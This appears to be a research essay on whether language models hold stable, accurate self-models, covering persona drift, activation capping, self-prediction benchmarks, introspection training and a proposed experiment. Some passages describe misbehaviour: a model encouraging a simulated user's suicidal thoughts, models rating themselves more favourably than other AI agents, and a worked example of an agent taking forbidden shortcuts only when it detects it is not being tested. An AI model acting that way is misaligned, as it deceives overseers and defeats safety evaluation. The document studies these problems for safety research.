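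They illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind until the end, but a dialogue agent only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose eight objects fit all its answers and the agent is equally likely to name any of them. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the new reply will name a different object seven times out of eight on average.

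The agent's character can be just as unstable. Suppose a model is at first 99% likely to be playing a friendly assistant and 1% likely to be playing a rogue AI from science fiction. If the next few messages are 50 times as likely in a story about the rogue as in one about the assistant, the odds go from 99:1 to 99:50, and the chance that the model is playing the rogue rises to about one in three.

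Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models, and post-training seems to make some difference. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's food test, the assistant model was more committed to an answer in advance than its base version.

### How firmly post-training fixes the assistant

On another view, post-training selects one of these characters, the assistant, and makes the model keep to it. Researchers can test this by looking for the character in the model's internal activity. One tool is the persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or suppress the trait by subtracting some of the vector from the model's activity.

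Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same idea to whole characters. They had three assistant models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five different prompts per role, and averaged the activity for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant sat close to the second end. They defined the assistant axis as

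v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity across the other roles).

Much of this axis seems to come from training on prediction. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activity of two base models, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often with a spiritual or religious purpose. Post-training apparently added other associations, such as being an AI.

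To measure drift, they had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They then calculated where the model's activity lay along the axis during each reply. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users described emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

"Drift" may be a misleading word for this. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the model responds mostly to the current message. If so, returning to coding should restore most of its assistant-like behaviour.

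Distance from the assistant also only roughly predicts harm. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon was especially likely to help with harmful requests.

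They then limited how far the model could move, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, the activity h becomes

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the position on the axis, τ is the lowest position allowed, and v has length one. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

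Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This figure comes from 1,100 prompts that deliberately gave the model a harmful persona, and Lu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on these same tests. They offer case studies for drift in ordinary conversation. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gradually came to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this. So it isn't clear how much capping reduces the harm from this kind of drift.

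A language model's self-description can change with the character it is playing. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from its assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The second answer suits the character, but a stable self-model would still have represented the system as a language model playing an economist.

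### Comparing a model's answers with its record

A model that stays in character as the assistant may still describe itself wrongly. *Strangers to Themselves* tests this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. It covers six small or medium models and three frontier models, and counts each frontier model twice, with and without extra reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

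In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then had the model predict these rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model does well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives way more often. When asked about itself, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so it scored nothing.

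The table gives average correlations across the evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
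| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A predictor that never consults the model therefore does much better than the model itself. But part of its advantage comes from things that all models share, such as finding the same subjects difficult, and a model could know itself well without beating it. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the behaviour is specific to one model as

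1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between that model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The estimates ranged from about 4% for academic ability to about 97% for some tests of agents that use tools.

So the models had something to report about their own behaviour, but they mostly failed to report it accurately. When a model was shown the exact questions, its answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The answers did add a little to what the other models' behaviour predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), but a model could achieve this by reading the questions well, without any special information about itself. Frontier models were no better in this respect. The models' answers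 resemble the error a predictor makes when it treats itself as an average player.

Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general did change the answers in one way, by making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. They also rated their own academic ability higher. Anyone relying on such predictions would do better to ask the model about AI systems in general.

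*Me, Myself, and π* reports a more favourable result. It asks models to predict, without reasoning aloud, details such as the fourth word of their answer to a given prompt, or the option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

Both findings may be right, because the tasks differ. To predict the fourth word of its answer, a model can start processing the prompt as if it were answering and use the result. It can't get a rate across hundreds of questions this way. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that such a rate exists only as a tendency in the weights, and that no single pass through the network represents it.

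One of its experiments supports this. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of how it would respond to particular prompts, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting features of its own answers to new prompts. But the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Training a model to predict itself

Another problem is that training a model to report its own tendencies can change them, because the same weights produce both the reports and the behaviour. Suppose researchers measure how often a model agrees with various kinds of statement, and fine-tune it to report those rates. If the fine-tuning also changes how often the model agrees, its reports may match only its earlier behaviour. Measuring again and retraining would help only if the behaviour eventually stopped changing.

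*Strangers to Themselves* tried one round of this on four models. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions correlated about 0.95 with both its old and its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most. The paper concludes that Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but the paper's figures make this less clear. As labelled, they show Llama's predictions correlating 0.93 with its new behaviour and only 0.74 with the old behaviour it had trained on. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated less with its new behaviour (0.85) than with its old behaviour (0.95).

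Some of the improvement on other tests did not come from self-knowledge. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation for Llama's self-reports rose by 0.22, but the correlation for predictions based on other models' behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical and therefore easier to predict.

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 saw a programming problem and estimated a 92% chance that its solution would use any of a list of common functions. Only one of its five solutions did. The score is

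1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48

and if constant guessing would have scored 0.80, the model's skill is 0.48 − 0.80 = −0.32.

In training, a model earned up to 1 point for a correct prediction about itself and 0.5 for answering in the right format. This training improved average skill at self-prediction in all three families of open models tested, on four datasets held out of training. It often also helped with kinds of question the models hadn't practised. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this.

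That is one of the few direct comparisons between learning to predict correct answers and learning from reward, and learning from reward worked better. But the reward was for self-knowledge, so the result doesn't show that rewarding a model for ordinary tasks would have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs also affect what it learns from, so the source of the training signal wasn't the only difference.

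The gains may not be specific to the self, either. A trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model predicted its own. But in another pairing, Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model predicting itself had an advantage on one kind of question.

### When behaviour changes and the labels don't

Zeng and colleagues took most of their correct answers from the model as it was before training, and found that updating the answers during training made no significant difference. A model trained on outdated answers could be learning to describe either its old or its current behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Introspective Coupling*.

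They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. From these they wrote fixed explanations, for example that the answer would change from A to B if the hint were removed. They then trained the model to give these explanations, with the loss

loss = (error on the explanations) + λ · KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

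where the second term discourages the model from changing how it answers, and λ sets its weight.

The model's behaviour changed a little anyway. Suppose it now answers B with or without the hint. In the training data, removing the hint still changes the answer, but for the model it no longer does. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in another experiment, on moral judgments that flatter the user, and 63% in a third, on refusals that depend on who is asking.

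Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It probably happens because each request for an explanation contains the original question. The easiest way to produce the right explanation is to work out the answer as usual and report what happens. A model that does this automatically reports its current behaviour.

Their measurements fit this account. When they copied internal activity from one question to another, the effect on the model's answer correlated with the effect on its explanation at 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 for a model trained without the second term in the loss. That model's behaviour had moved much further from the original, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new one.

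If coupling comes from the model reporting its own answers, it should fail when those answers usually differ from the training labels. To test this, Guo and colleagues rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random errors. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old model and the new one.

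But agreement can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Perhaps systematic differences between models disrupt learning less than random errors do. Varying the learning rate also produced some evidence against the agreement hypothesis.

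In a more demanding test, the researchers deliberately changed the model's behaviour. They trained it to explain its answers to ordinary questions while also training it to answer nonsense questions full of invented words, without any explanations. The model then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to those nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and to new nonsense questions 79.8% of the time. Its explanations also matched its changed behaviour when the added training was more realistic, such as training on warm, empathetic dialogue that made it more sycophantic.

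These explanations are the closest thing in language models to a self-model that updates when the system changes. The training used no outside reward and, in the main experiments, no closed loop. But it explicitly taught the models to explain themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary prediction would produce the same ability. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, so they haven't shown that the self-model would hold if the task changed.

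Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked at a wider range of changes. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and scored each one's willingness to help with harmful requests from 1 to 5. For example, a model whose average score on requests about cyberattacks rose from 1.4 to 1.9 after fine-tuning would count as 0.5 points riskier. They trained a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a fine-tuned model to make it describe such shifts.

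The method worked to some extent on models and kinds of harm that weren't in the training data, and worked better when the extra weights received the effect of the fine-tuning as a separate input. Yoshida and colleagues therefore show that a model's activity carries information about how its behaviour has changed. But they attached the part that reads this information and trained it with labels, and the fine-tuned models had not developed it themselves.

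### Knowing the situation

A model can also have a lasting character without knowing much about its circumstances, or the reverse. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a helpful assistant whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup final. It says that France are the world champions because they won in 2018. Its character is as intended, but it doesn't know what year it is.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is knowledge of this kind. Reward training can favour it even if no one intends to teach it. Suppose half of the training tasks are safety tests, where taking a forbidden shortcut loses the agent 1 point, and the other half are ordinary tasks, where the same shortcut gains it 1 point. An agent that can't tell them apart averages 0 whether it always takes the shortcut or never does. An agent that can tell them apart takes the shortcut only in ordinary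 tasks and averages 0.5.

This agent can tell when it is being tested, and this makes its behaviour less consistent. Growing evaluation awareness is therefore not evidence that a model is developing a more stable character. To describe itself correctly, the agent would have to represent that it takes the shortcut only when nobody is testing it. If it said "I don't take shortcuts", its behaviour in every safety test would match that false claim.

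The same problem affects studies of self-prediction, because they compare a model's statements with its behaviour in tests. *Strangers to Themselves* acknowledges that its controls can't detect evaluation awareness. Several frontier models behaved almost uniformly well in its tests of agents, which may be because they are safe or because they recognised that they were being tested.

### Whether models learned it all from text about AI

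Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems, including science fiction, technical papers and conversations with earlier assistants. A model's apparent self-knowledge could be only a summary of this text. That is probably true of present models' descriptions of their general tendencies, since those descriptions are mostly generic and much of the assistant's character was available before post-training.

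A model's self-description can be accurate even if the model learned it from text. If post-training makes a model behave like the assistants described in its training text, a generic description of them will fit it. That description becomes unreliable when the model behaves differently from those assistants, which is also when a developer most needs an accurate one. The self-ratings of Vaugrante and colleagues' harmful trivia models did reflect such a difference, though not always accurately.

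The objection doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues' nonsense questions. The model could not have learned from the internet how it would answer questions made of invented words, and its answers to the new ones were close to random. A version of the model that had learned to explain itself but had never trained on nonsense predicted those answers no better than chance. The model trained on nonsense must have used its own processing to predict them, though it may still have learned from human text what an explanation is and how to phrase one.

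## A comparison that would separate the explanations

No one seems to have run an experiment that changes only an agent's training signal and then tests whether its self-model survives. The experiment proposed below has no results yet, and the figures labeled hypothetical are invented.

### Studies that have run parts of it

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one chose where they went. Only the kitten that chose learned to see adequately. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the same arrangement for agents that play Atari games. An active agent learned by playing, and a passive agent with the same architecture learned from the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order. The passive agent usually failed to learn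 the game. This design separates acting from watching, but Ostrovski and colleagues trained their agents only on game scores and didn't look for self-models.

The table shows how much of the full comparison this study and four others cover.

| Study | Training signals | Whose actions the network learns from | Tasks in training | Looked for a self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye | Prediction | Its own, or matched noise | One | Yes |
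| Ostrovski and colleagues | Reward | Its own, or another agent's | One | No |
| Jhunjhunwala and colleagues | Reward | Its own | One or several | Yes |
| Kutscher and colleagues | 20 intrinsic objectives and one reward | Its own | One | Only for future turns |
| Keller and colleagues | 24 intrinsic objectives and task reward | Its own | One, then tests on others | No |

None of these studies changed an agent's body after training, but Keller and colleagues show why it isn't enough to vary one thing at a time. They combined their intrinsic objectives with three ways for the world model to learn from what the agent observes. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, curiosity did best when the model had to reconstruct the images it received, while empowerment and related objectives did better with models that skipped reconstruction. The effect of an objective therefore depended on how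 the model learned, and its effect on self-models could depend on that too.

### Five signals for one network

The simulated four-legged robot would be a good body to start with, because Jhunjhunwala and colleagues have already found a candidate self-model in it. A recurrent network of a few hundred units would receive the robot's joint angles and a view of its surroundings. One output layer would set the motor commands and another would predict the next observation.

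Five versions of the network would differ in what trains the recurrent part:

- **Prediction:** the error in predicting the next observation. The motor layer keeps fixed random weights, with some noise added to its commands.
- **Curiosity:** a reward for improvement in a separate predictive model.
- **Empowerment:** a reward for actions that a separate network can identify from their results.
- **Extrinsic reward:** a score for reaching a target.
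- **Shuffled reward:** the same scores as in the previous version, but in random order, so that they say nothing about the robot's behaviour.

In the last four versions, the prediction layer still learns, so that researchers can measure agency gain, but its errors don't change the recurrent part. The errors of the separate models for curiosity and empowerment mustn't change it either, a rule that Keller and colleagues follow in their agents. Otherwise a predictive objective could produce the self-model, and researchers would wrongly attribute it to empowerment.

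The empowerment reward also has to measure what an action changes, given the current state. Belikov warns against rewarding only a link between the action and the current state. An agent could earn that reward by always turning left in one room and right in another. It would have almost no agency gain, like the robot that always turns left at a red wall.

The experiment would cross each signal with three other choices: whether the network learns from its own actions or another agent's, whether it trains on one task or several, and whether it receives an action copy. Prediction and curiosity have no task in the usual sense, so three rooms could serve as the tasks for every signal, one with a flat floor, one with a ramp and one with loose blocks. Some robots would stay in one room, and others would rotate through all three for the same total time. Only the robots trained on extrinsic or shuffled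 reward would receive scores.

The rooms should also contain a light like the hidden switch, and the score should depend on it in half of the runs with extrinsic reward. Otherwise, a poor result for the reward-trained agents might just mean that the task didn't require self-knowledge.

This makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 versions, or 400 training runs with ten random seeds per version. Kutscher and colleagues' simulated flies took between 108 and 175 hours each on one graphics processor, so 400 runs would take between 43,000 and 70,000 processor-hours. A simpler body would need much less computing time, and researchers could start with prediction and extrinsic reward, which need only 16 versions.

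### A network that receives another agent's experience

The comparison would pair each acting network with a yoked network that never controls the robot during training. The yoked network would receive the acting network's stream of observations, actions and rewards, and train on the same signal. If the acting network formed the better self-model, more varied experience couldn't be the reason, because both had the same experience.

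The two networks need different starting weights, because with the same weights and the same batches in the same order, they would remain identical throughout training. The comparison tests the effect of a difference in where the actions came from, since only one network's own internal activity produced the actions in the stream.

Ostrovski and colleagues' results suggest that a yoked network trained on reward might have a poor self-model simply because it has learned little about anything. Across 57 Atari games, their passive and active agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Giving the passive agent the active agent's learning targets barely helped. The main cause seems to be that the passive agent misjudges actions that the active agent rarely takes, and can't correct its errors by trying those actions itself.

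In Atari, the gap narrowed substantially when the active agent took more random actions. The acting robots should therefore take a fixed share of random actions, the same for all five signals. The problem should also be smaller for prediction, because a yoked predictor only has to predict what happens in the recorded stream.

Yoking can also separate a signal's direct effect on the network from its effect through the data. Researchers could record one robot's experience and train a new network on that record with each of the five signals. Differences among these networks would have to come from the signals' direct effect. Training several networks on prediction, each from a different robot's record, would show the effect of the data. The distinction matters most for the prediction-trained robot. Nothing in its training favors other movements over flailing, so it may learn little about walking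 from its own experience.

The shuffled reward tests whether reinforcement-learning updates produce the representation even when they carry no useful information. Comparing versions with and without the action copy shows whether a network can infer its actions from sensory input and memory or needs the copy. An untrained network shows how much a probe can read from random weights. In Kutscher and colleagues' five untrained networks, a classifier could identify the direction of a turn in progress with 81% to 96% accuracy.

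### What to measure

Researchers would train probes to read three facts from each network's activity: whether the robot's own command caused the latest change in what it sees, what the robot will do two seconds from now, and how long its legs are. A probe can learn to read leg length only if leg length varies, so every robot should train with legs that differ slightly between episodes. Researchers should fit the probes on some runs and test them on others.

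To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers would remove the part of its activity that the probe reads and measure how much worse the network does on its own training objective. They would then do the same with an equally large part chosen at random, because general damage would otherwise look like evidence of a self-model. Suppose the first removal erases 12% of what the network gained from training and the second erases 3%. The lesion effect is the difference, 9 percentage points.

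A further test compares how well the network predicts its own actions with how well it predicts those of a twin, trained in the same way from different starting weights. If it predicts both equally well, it has learned what robots like it tend to do rather than what it in particular will do. Ye tried a related test in which the small recurrent network had to detect another agent's actions in a signal that both could affect, and it detected fewer than 3% of them. Ye attributes this to the difficulty of separating two weak sources in one channel, so the robot should see its twin's actions in a separate recording.

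Agency gain is also a useful measure. Ye's test of replacing the action input with zero can give impressive results even for a network whose action never varies. In one such version, the prediction error rose 141-fold on average because the predictor had adapted to a constant input, although agency gain was close to zero. However, agency gain is not a suitable score for an agent trained to maximise it.

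They would take all these measures before and after each of four changes:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New task | The robot moves to an unfamiliar room |
| New body | The researchers shorten one leg |
| New objective | Another of the five signals replaces the original one |
| No signal | The original signal stops |

The last change needs two versions. With the weights frozen, it tests whether the network's activity sustains the representation, which Ye's removal test was also meant to check. With weight decay left on, it tests whether the representation lasts when nothing maintains it.

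A fifth change could adapt a procedure from Ostrovski and colleagues. They copied a partly trained agent, stopped the original from learning but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the original's games. The copy rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. Comparing such a copy with another that keeps learning from its own actions could show whether a self-model also decays when a network stops choosing its own data.

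### A score for retention

Raw accuracy is hard to compare before and after a change, because a probe that has lost all its information still scores at chance. The retention score corrects for this:

R = (after − chance) / (before − chance).

A score of 1 means that the probe's whole advantage over chance survived, and 0 means that none of it did. In Ye's removal test, the probe chose between "acting" and "quiet", so chance is 50% if the two are equally common. For the network that controlled its actions,

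R = (94.9 − 50) / (95.3 − 50) = 0.99,

and for the one that didn't,

R = (53.9 − 50) / (91.9 − 50) = 0.09.

Dividing the second network's raw accuracies would give 0.59, which would make it look as if more than half of the representation had survived. The score makes the difference between the networks clearer, but it doesn't rule out that the second network's classifier only fit its training labels.

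The assumed chance level can change retention substantially. Ye's figures for the "recently acted" label fell from 80% to 70% when only the prediction loss remained. That is a retention of 0.67 if the classifier chose between two classes, but 0.79 if it chose among three.

For many variables, an untrained network is a better baseline than random guessing. A classifier could detect a turn in progress from the trained DIAYN fly's network with 98.5% accuracy, and from the untrained network with 81.2%. Suppose that, after some change, the trained network's accuracy fell to 85%. Retention would be 0.72 with a baseline of 50%, but only 0.22 with a baseline of 81.2%, because most of the remaining accuracy above 50% would be there without any training.

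The retention score is also unreliable when starting accuracy is close to chance. If chance is 50%, a rise from 52% to 54% would give a score of 2. It would be sensible to calculate the score only when starting accuracy is at least ten percentage points above chance.

Researchers should calculate retention once with the original probe and once with a new probe fitted after the change. If only the new probe succeeds, the network has kept the information but now encodes it differently.

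### Retention without rigidity

A network that never changed would have perfect retention, so updating needs its own score:

U = (new estimate − old value) / (new value − old value).

Suppose the researchers shorten a leg from 20 cm to 12 cm. After some practice, the probe reads 14 cm from the network's activity, so U = (14 − 20) / (12 − 20) = 0.75. If it still reads 20 cm, U is zero. The slippery floor would again serve as a check, because if the estimate changes there too, it probably reflects how badly the agent is walking.

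Retention (R) should cover facts that stayed the same when the leg changed, such as the lengths of the other legs and which changes the robot causes. The network's overall stability would be the lower of R and its score for updating (U). A rigid network with R = 1 and U = 0 then scores zero, as does a network that forgets everything when the leg changes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the stability expected under four hypotheses. Each is stated in its strongest form, in which a single ingredient is enough for a stable self-model as long as the training signal carries some information.

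| Version | Prediction suffices | The closed loop matters | Task variety matters | Reward matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, yoked, one room | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Prediction, acting, one room | High | High | Low | Low |
| Prediction, yoked, three rooms | High | Low | High | Low |
| Extrinsic reward, yoked, one room | Either | Low | Low | High |
| Extrinsic reward, acting, one room | Either | High | Low | High |
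| Shuffled reward, acting, three rooms | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If prediction is sufficient, reward might or might not work too, so two entries are left open. The row for a yoked network trained on extrinsic reward is the least reliable because passive agents have trouble learning. Every hypothesis predicts a low score in the last row, so a high score there would suggest that the network's design or the probe had produced the apparent self-model.

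Training agents on curiosity or empowerment helps to test the reward hypothesis. If these agents form self-models as stable as those of agents trained on extrinsic reward, then stable self-models probably depend on reinforcement learning with an informative reward, whether or not that reward comes from outside the agent. If only extrinsic reward produces stable self-models, the source of the reward matters.

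The real answer may be a combination. The following stability scores are hypothetical, and all come from networks trained on prediction.

| | One room | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Yoked | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Acting | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Acting adds 0.15 in one room, and having three rooms adds 0.10 for a yoked network. If these effects added up, the acting network with three rooms would score 0.45. It scores 0.85, so the interaction is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. The closed loop would then help mainly when there are various things to do. Researchers would conclude that acting hardly matters if they tested one room, but that it matters a great deal if they tested three.

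Suppose training on extrinsic reward gave the same scores except for 0.45 in the last cell. Reward-trained networks would then benefit from acting and from variety separately, but only prediction-trained networks would benefit further from combining them. An experiment that compared the two signals in one room could not reveal this difference.

Interactions take many runs to measure. If stability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, ten runs per version give the interaction a standard error of

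2 × 0.10 / √10 ≈ 0.06.

That is easily enough to detect an interaction of 0.40, but not one of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to a third of 0.10 would take 36 runs per version.

### Other explanations to rule out

A powerful probe can work out a variable that the network doesn't represent, and trying several probes makes this problem worse. Kutscher and colleagues read each network in seven ways and reported the best result. For one untrained network, the seven scores for predicting a later turn ran from 50.3% to 55.8%, so choosing the best one made random weights look slightly informative. Predicting the turn from the raw body sensations scored higher still, at 58.1%. Researchers should use separate runs to choose where to place the probe, keep the probe simple, and apply the same probe to the untrained network and to the raw input.

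Competence is harder to equalise. A robot that walks well experiences more of its world than one that falls over, and might have a better self-model for that reason alone. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues trained each behaviour until performance levelled off, so a phase could last from 250 million to 1.5 billion simulated steps. Equal competence can therefore mean very unequal training, so researchers should compare the agents twice, once after equal training and once at equal competence.

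Robots trained on prediction or curiosity have no task score to compare. Keller and colleagues tested world models by keeping the world model fixed and briefly training new components to perform a task with it. Researchers could do the same with a new motor layer for each robot and compare how well the robots walk.

Task rewards can also contain hidden instructions about the body, such as the terms for upright posture and smooth movement in Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' rewards. A robot that must keep its next command close to its last one has a reason to remember the last one, whatever its task. Kutscher and colleagues' reward for finding a smell avoids this. For each decision it is

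r = (previous distance − current distance) − 0.01 + 10 on arrival,

where the distances are to the source of the smell. It has no term for posture, effort or smooth movement. The main comparison should use a reward like this, with body terms added only in a separate version.

### The same comparison in language models

A language-model version could train copies of one base checkpoint, such as a public OLMo model, on different signals. Each copy would write short programs, a computer would run them, and the results would appear in the transcript.

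The results have to come from outside the model. If x is text that the model has just sampled from itself with probability p(x), the average gradient of its prediction training is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Predicting its own fresh text therefore gives the model nothing to learn on average. Predicting what its programs do is different, because the computer's output can prove it wrong.

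| Version | Learns from | Informative outside score | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, acting | Its own new programs and their results | No | Yes |
| Prediction, yoked | Another copy's programs and their results | No | No |
| Preference training, fixed pairs | Pairs of programs sampled once from the base model | Yes | No |
| Preference training, fresh pairs | New pairs of its own programs in each round | Yes | Yes |
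| Reinforcement learning | Its own new programs | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, shuffled scores | Its own new programs | No | Yes |

In each preference pair, the better program is the one that passes the tests, and reinforcement learning uses the same tests as its score. Comparing fixed with fresh pairs shows the effect of closing the loop without changing the kind of outside judgment, and comparing fresh pairs with reinforcement learning shows the effect of the training method.

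Parts of this comparison already exist. Macar and colleagues' DPO experiments resemble the version with fixed pairs. Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal experiments combined reward with prediction but didn't test self-knowledge.

All copies should see the same problems and train on the same number of tokens. Comparing them when they pass the same share of tests would also be useful, but the padlock experiment suggests that the prediction-trained copies may never catch up. A second comparison could therefore match the copies by how far their outputs have moved from the base model's.

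Researchers could briefly train every copy, including one with no other further training, to answer questions about itself as a consistent speaker, using facts unrelated to the test. Any difference in the copies' answers would then be less likely to come from learning to talk like an assistant.

The hardest confound to remove is text about AI, but researchers can test the copies on facts that no such text contains. Before the copies start training on different signals, researchers could use the same method to teach each one a randomly chosen habit, such as preferring one invented word to another when naming a variable. Each copy would then predict its own choices and those of a copy with the opposite habit, without seeing examples of either. If it predicts the same word for both, it may be reporting its own habit without knowing that the habit is its own.

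The researchers would later reverse the habit, as the equivalent of shortening the robot's leg, by training the copy only on the new choices, without any descriptions of them. Suppose a copy names its preferred word correctly 90% of the time before the reversal. If it then chooses the new word but still names the old one 90% of the time, its self-description is stable only in the sense that it hasn't changed to match the new behavior.
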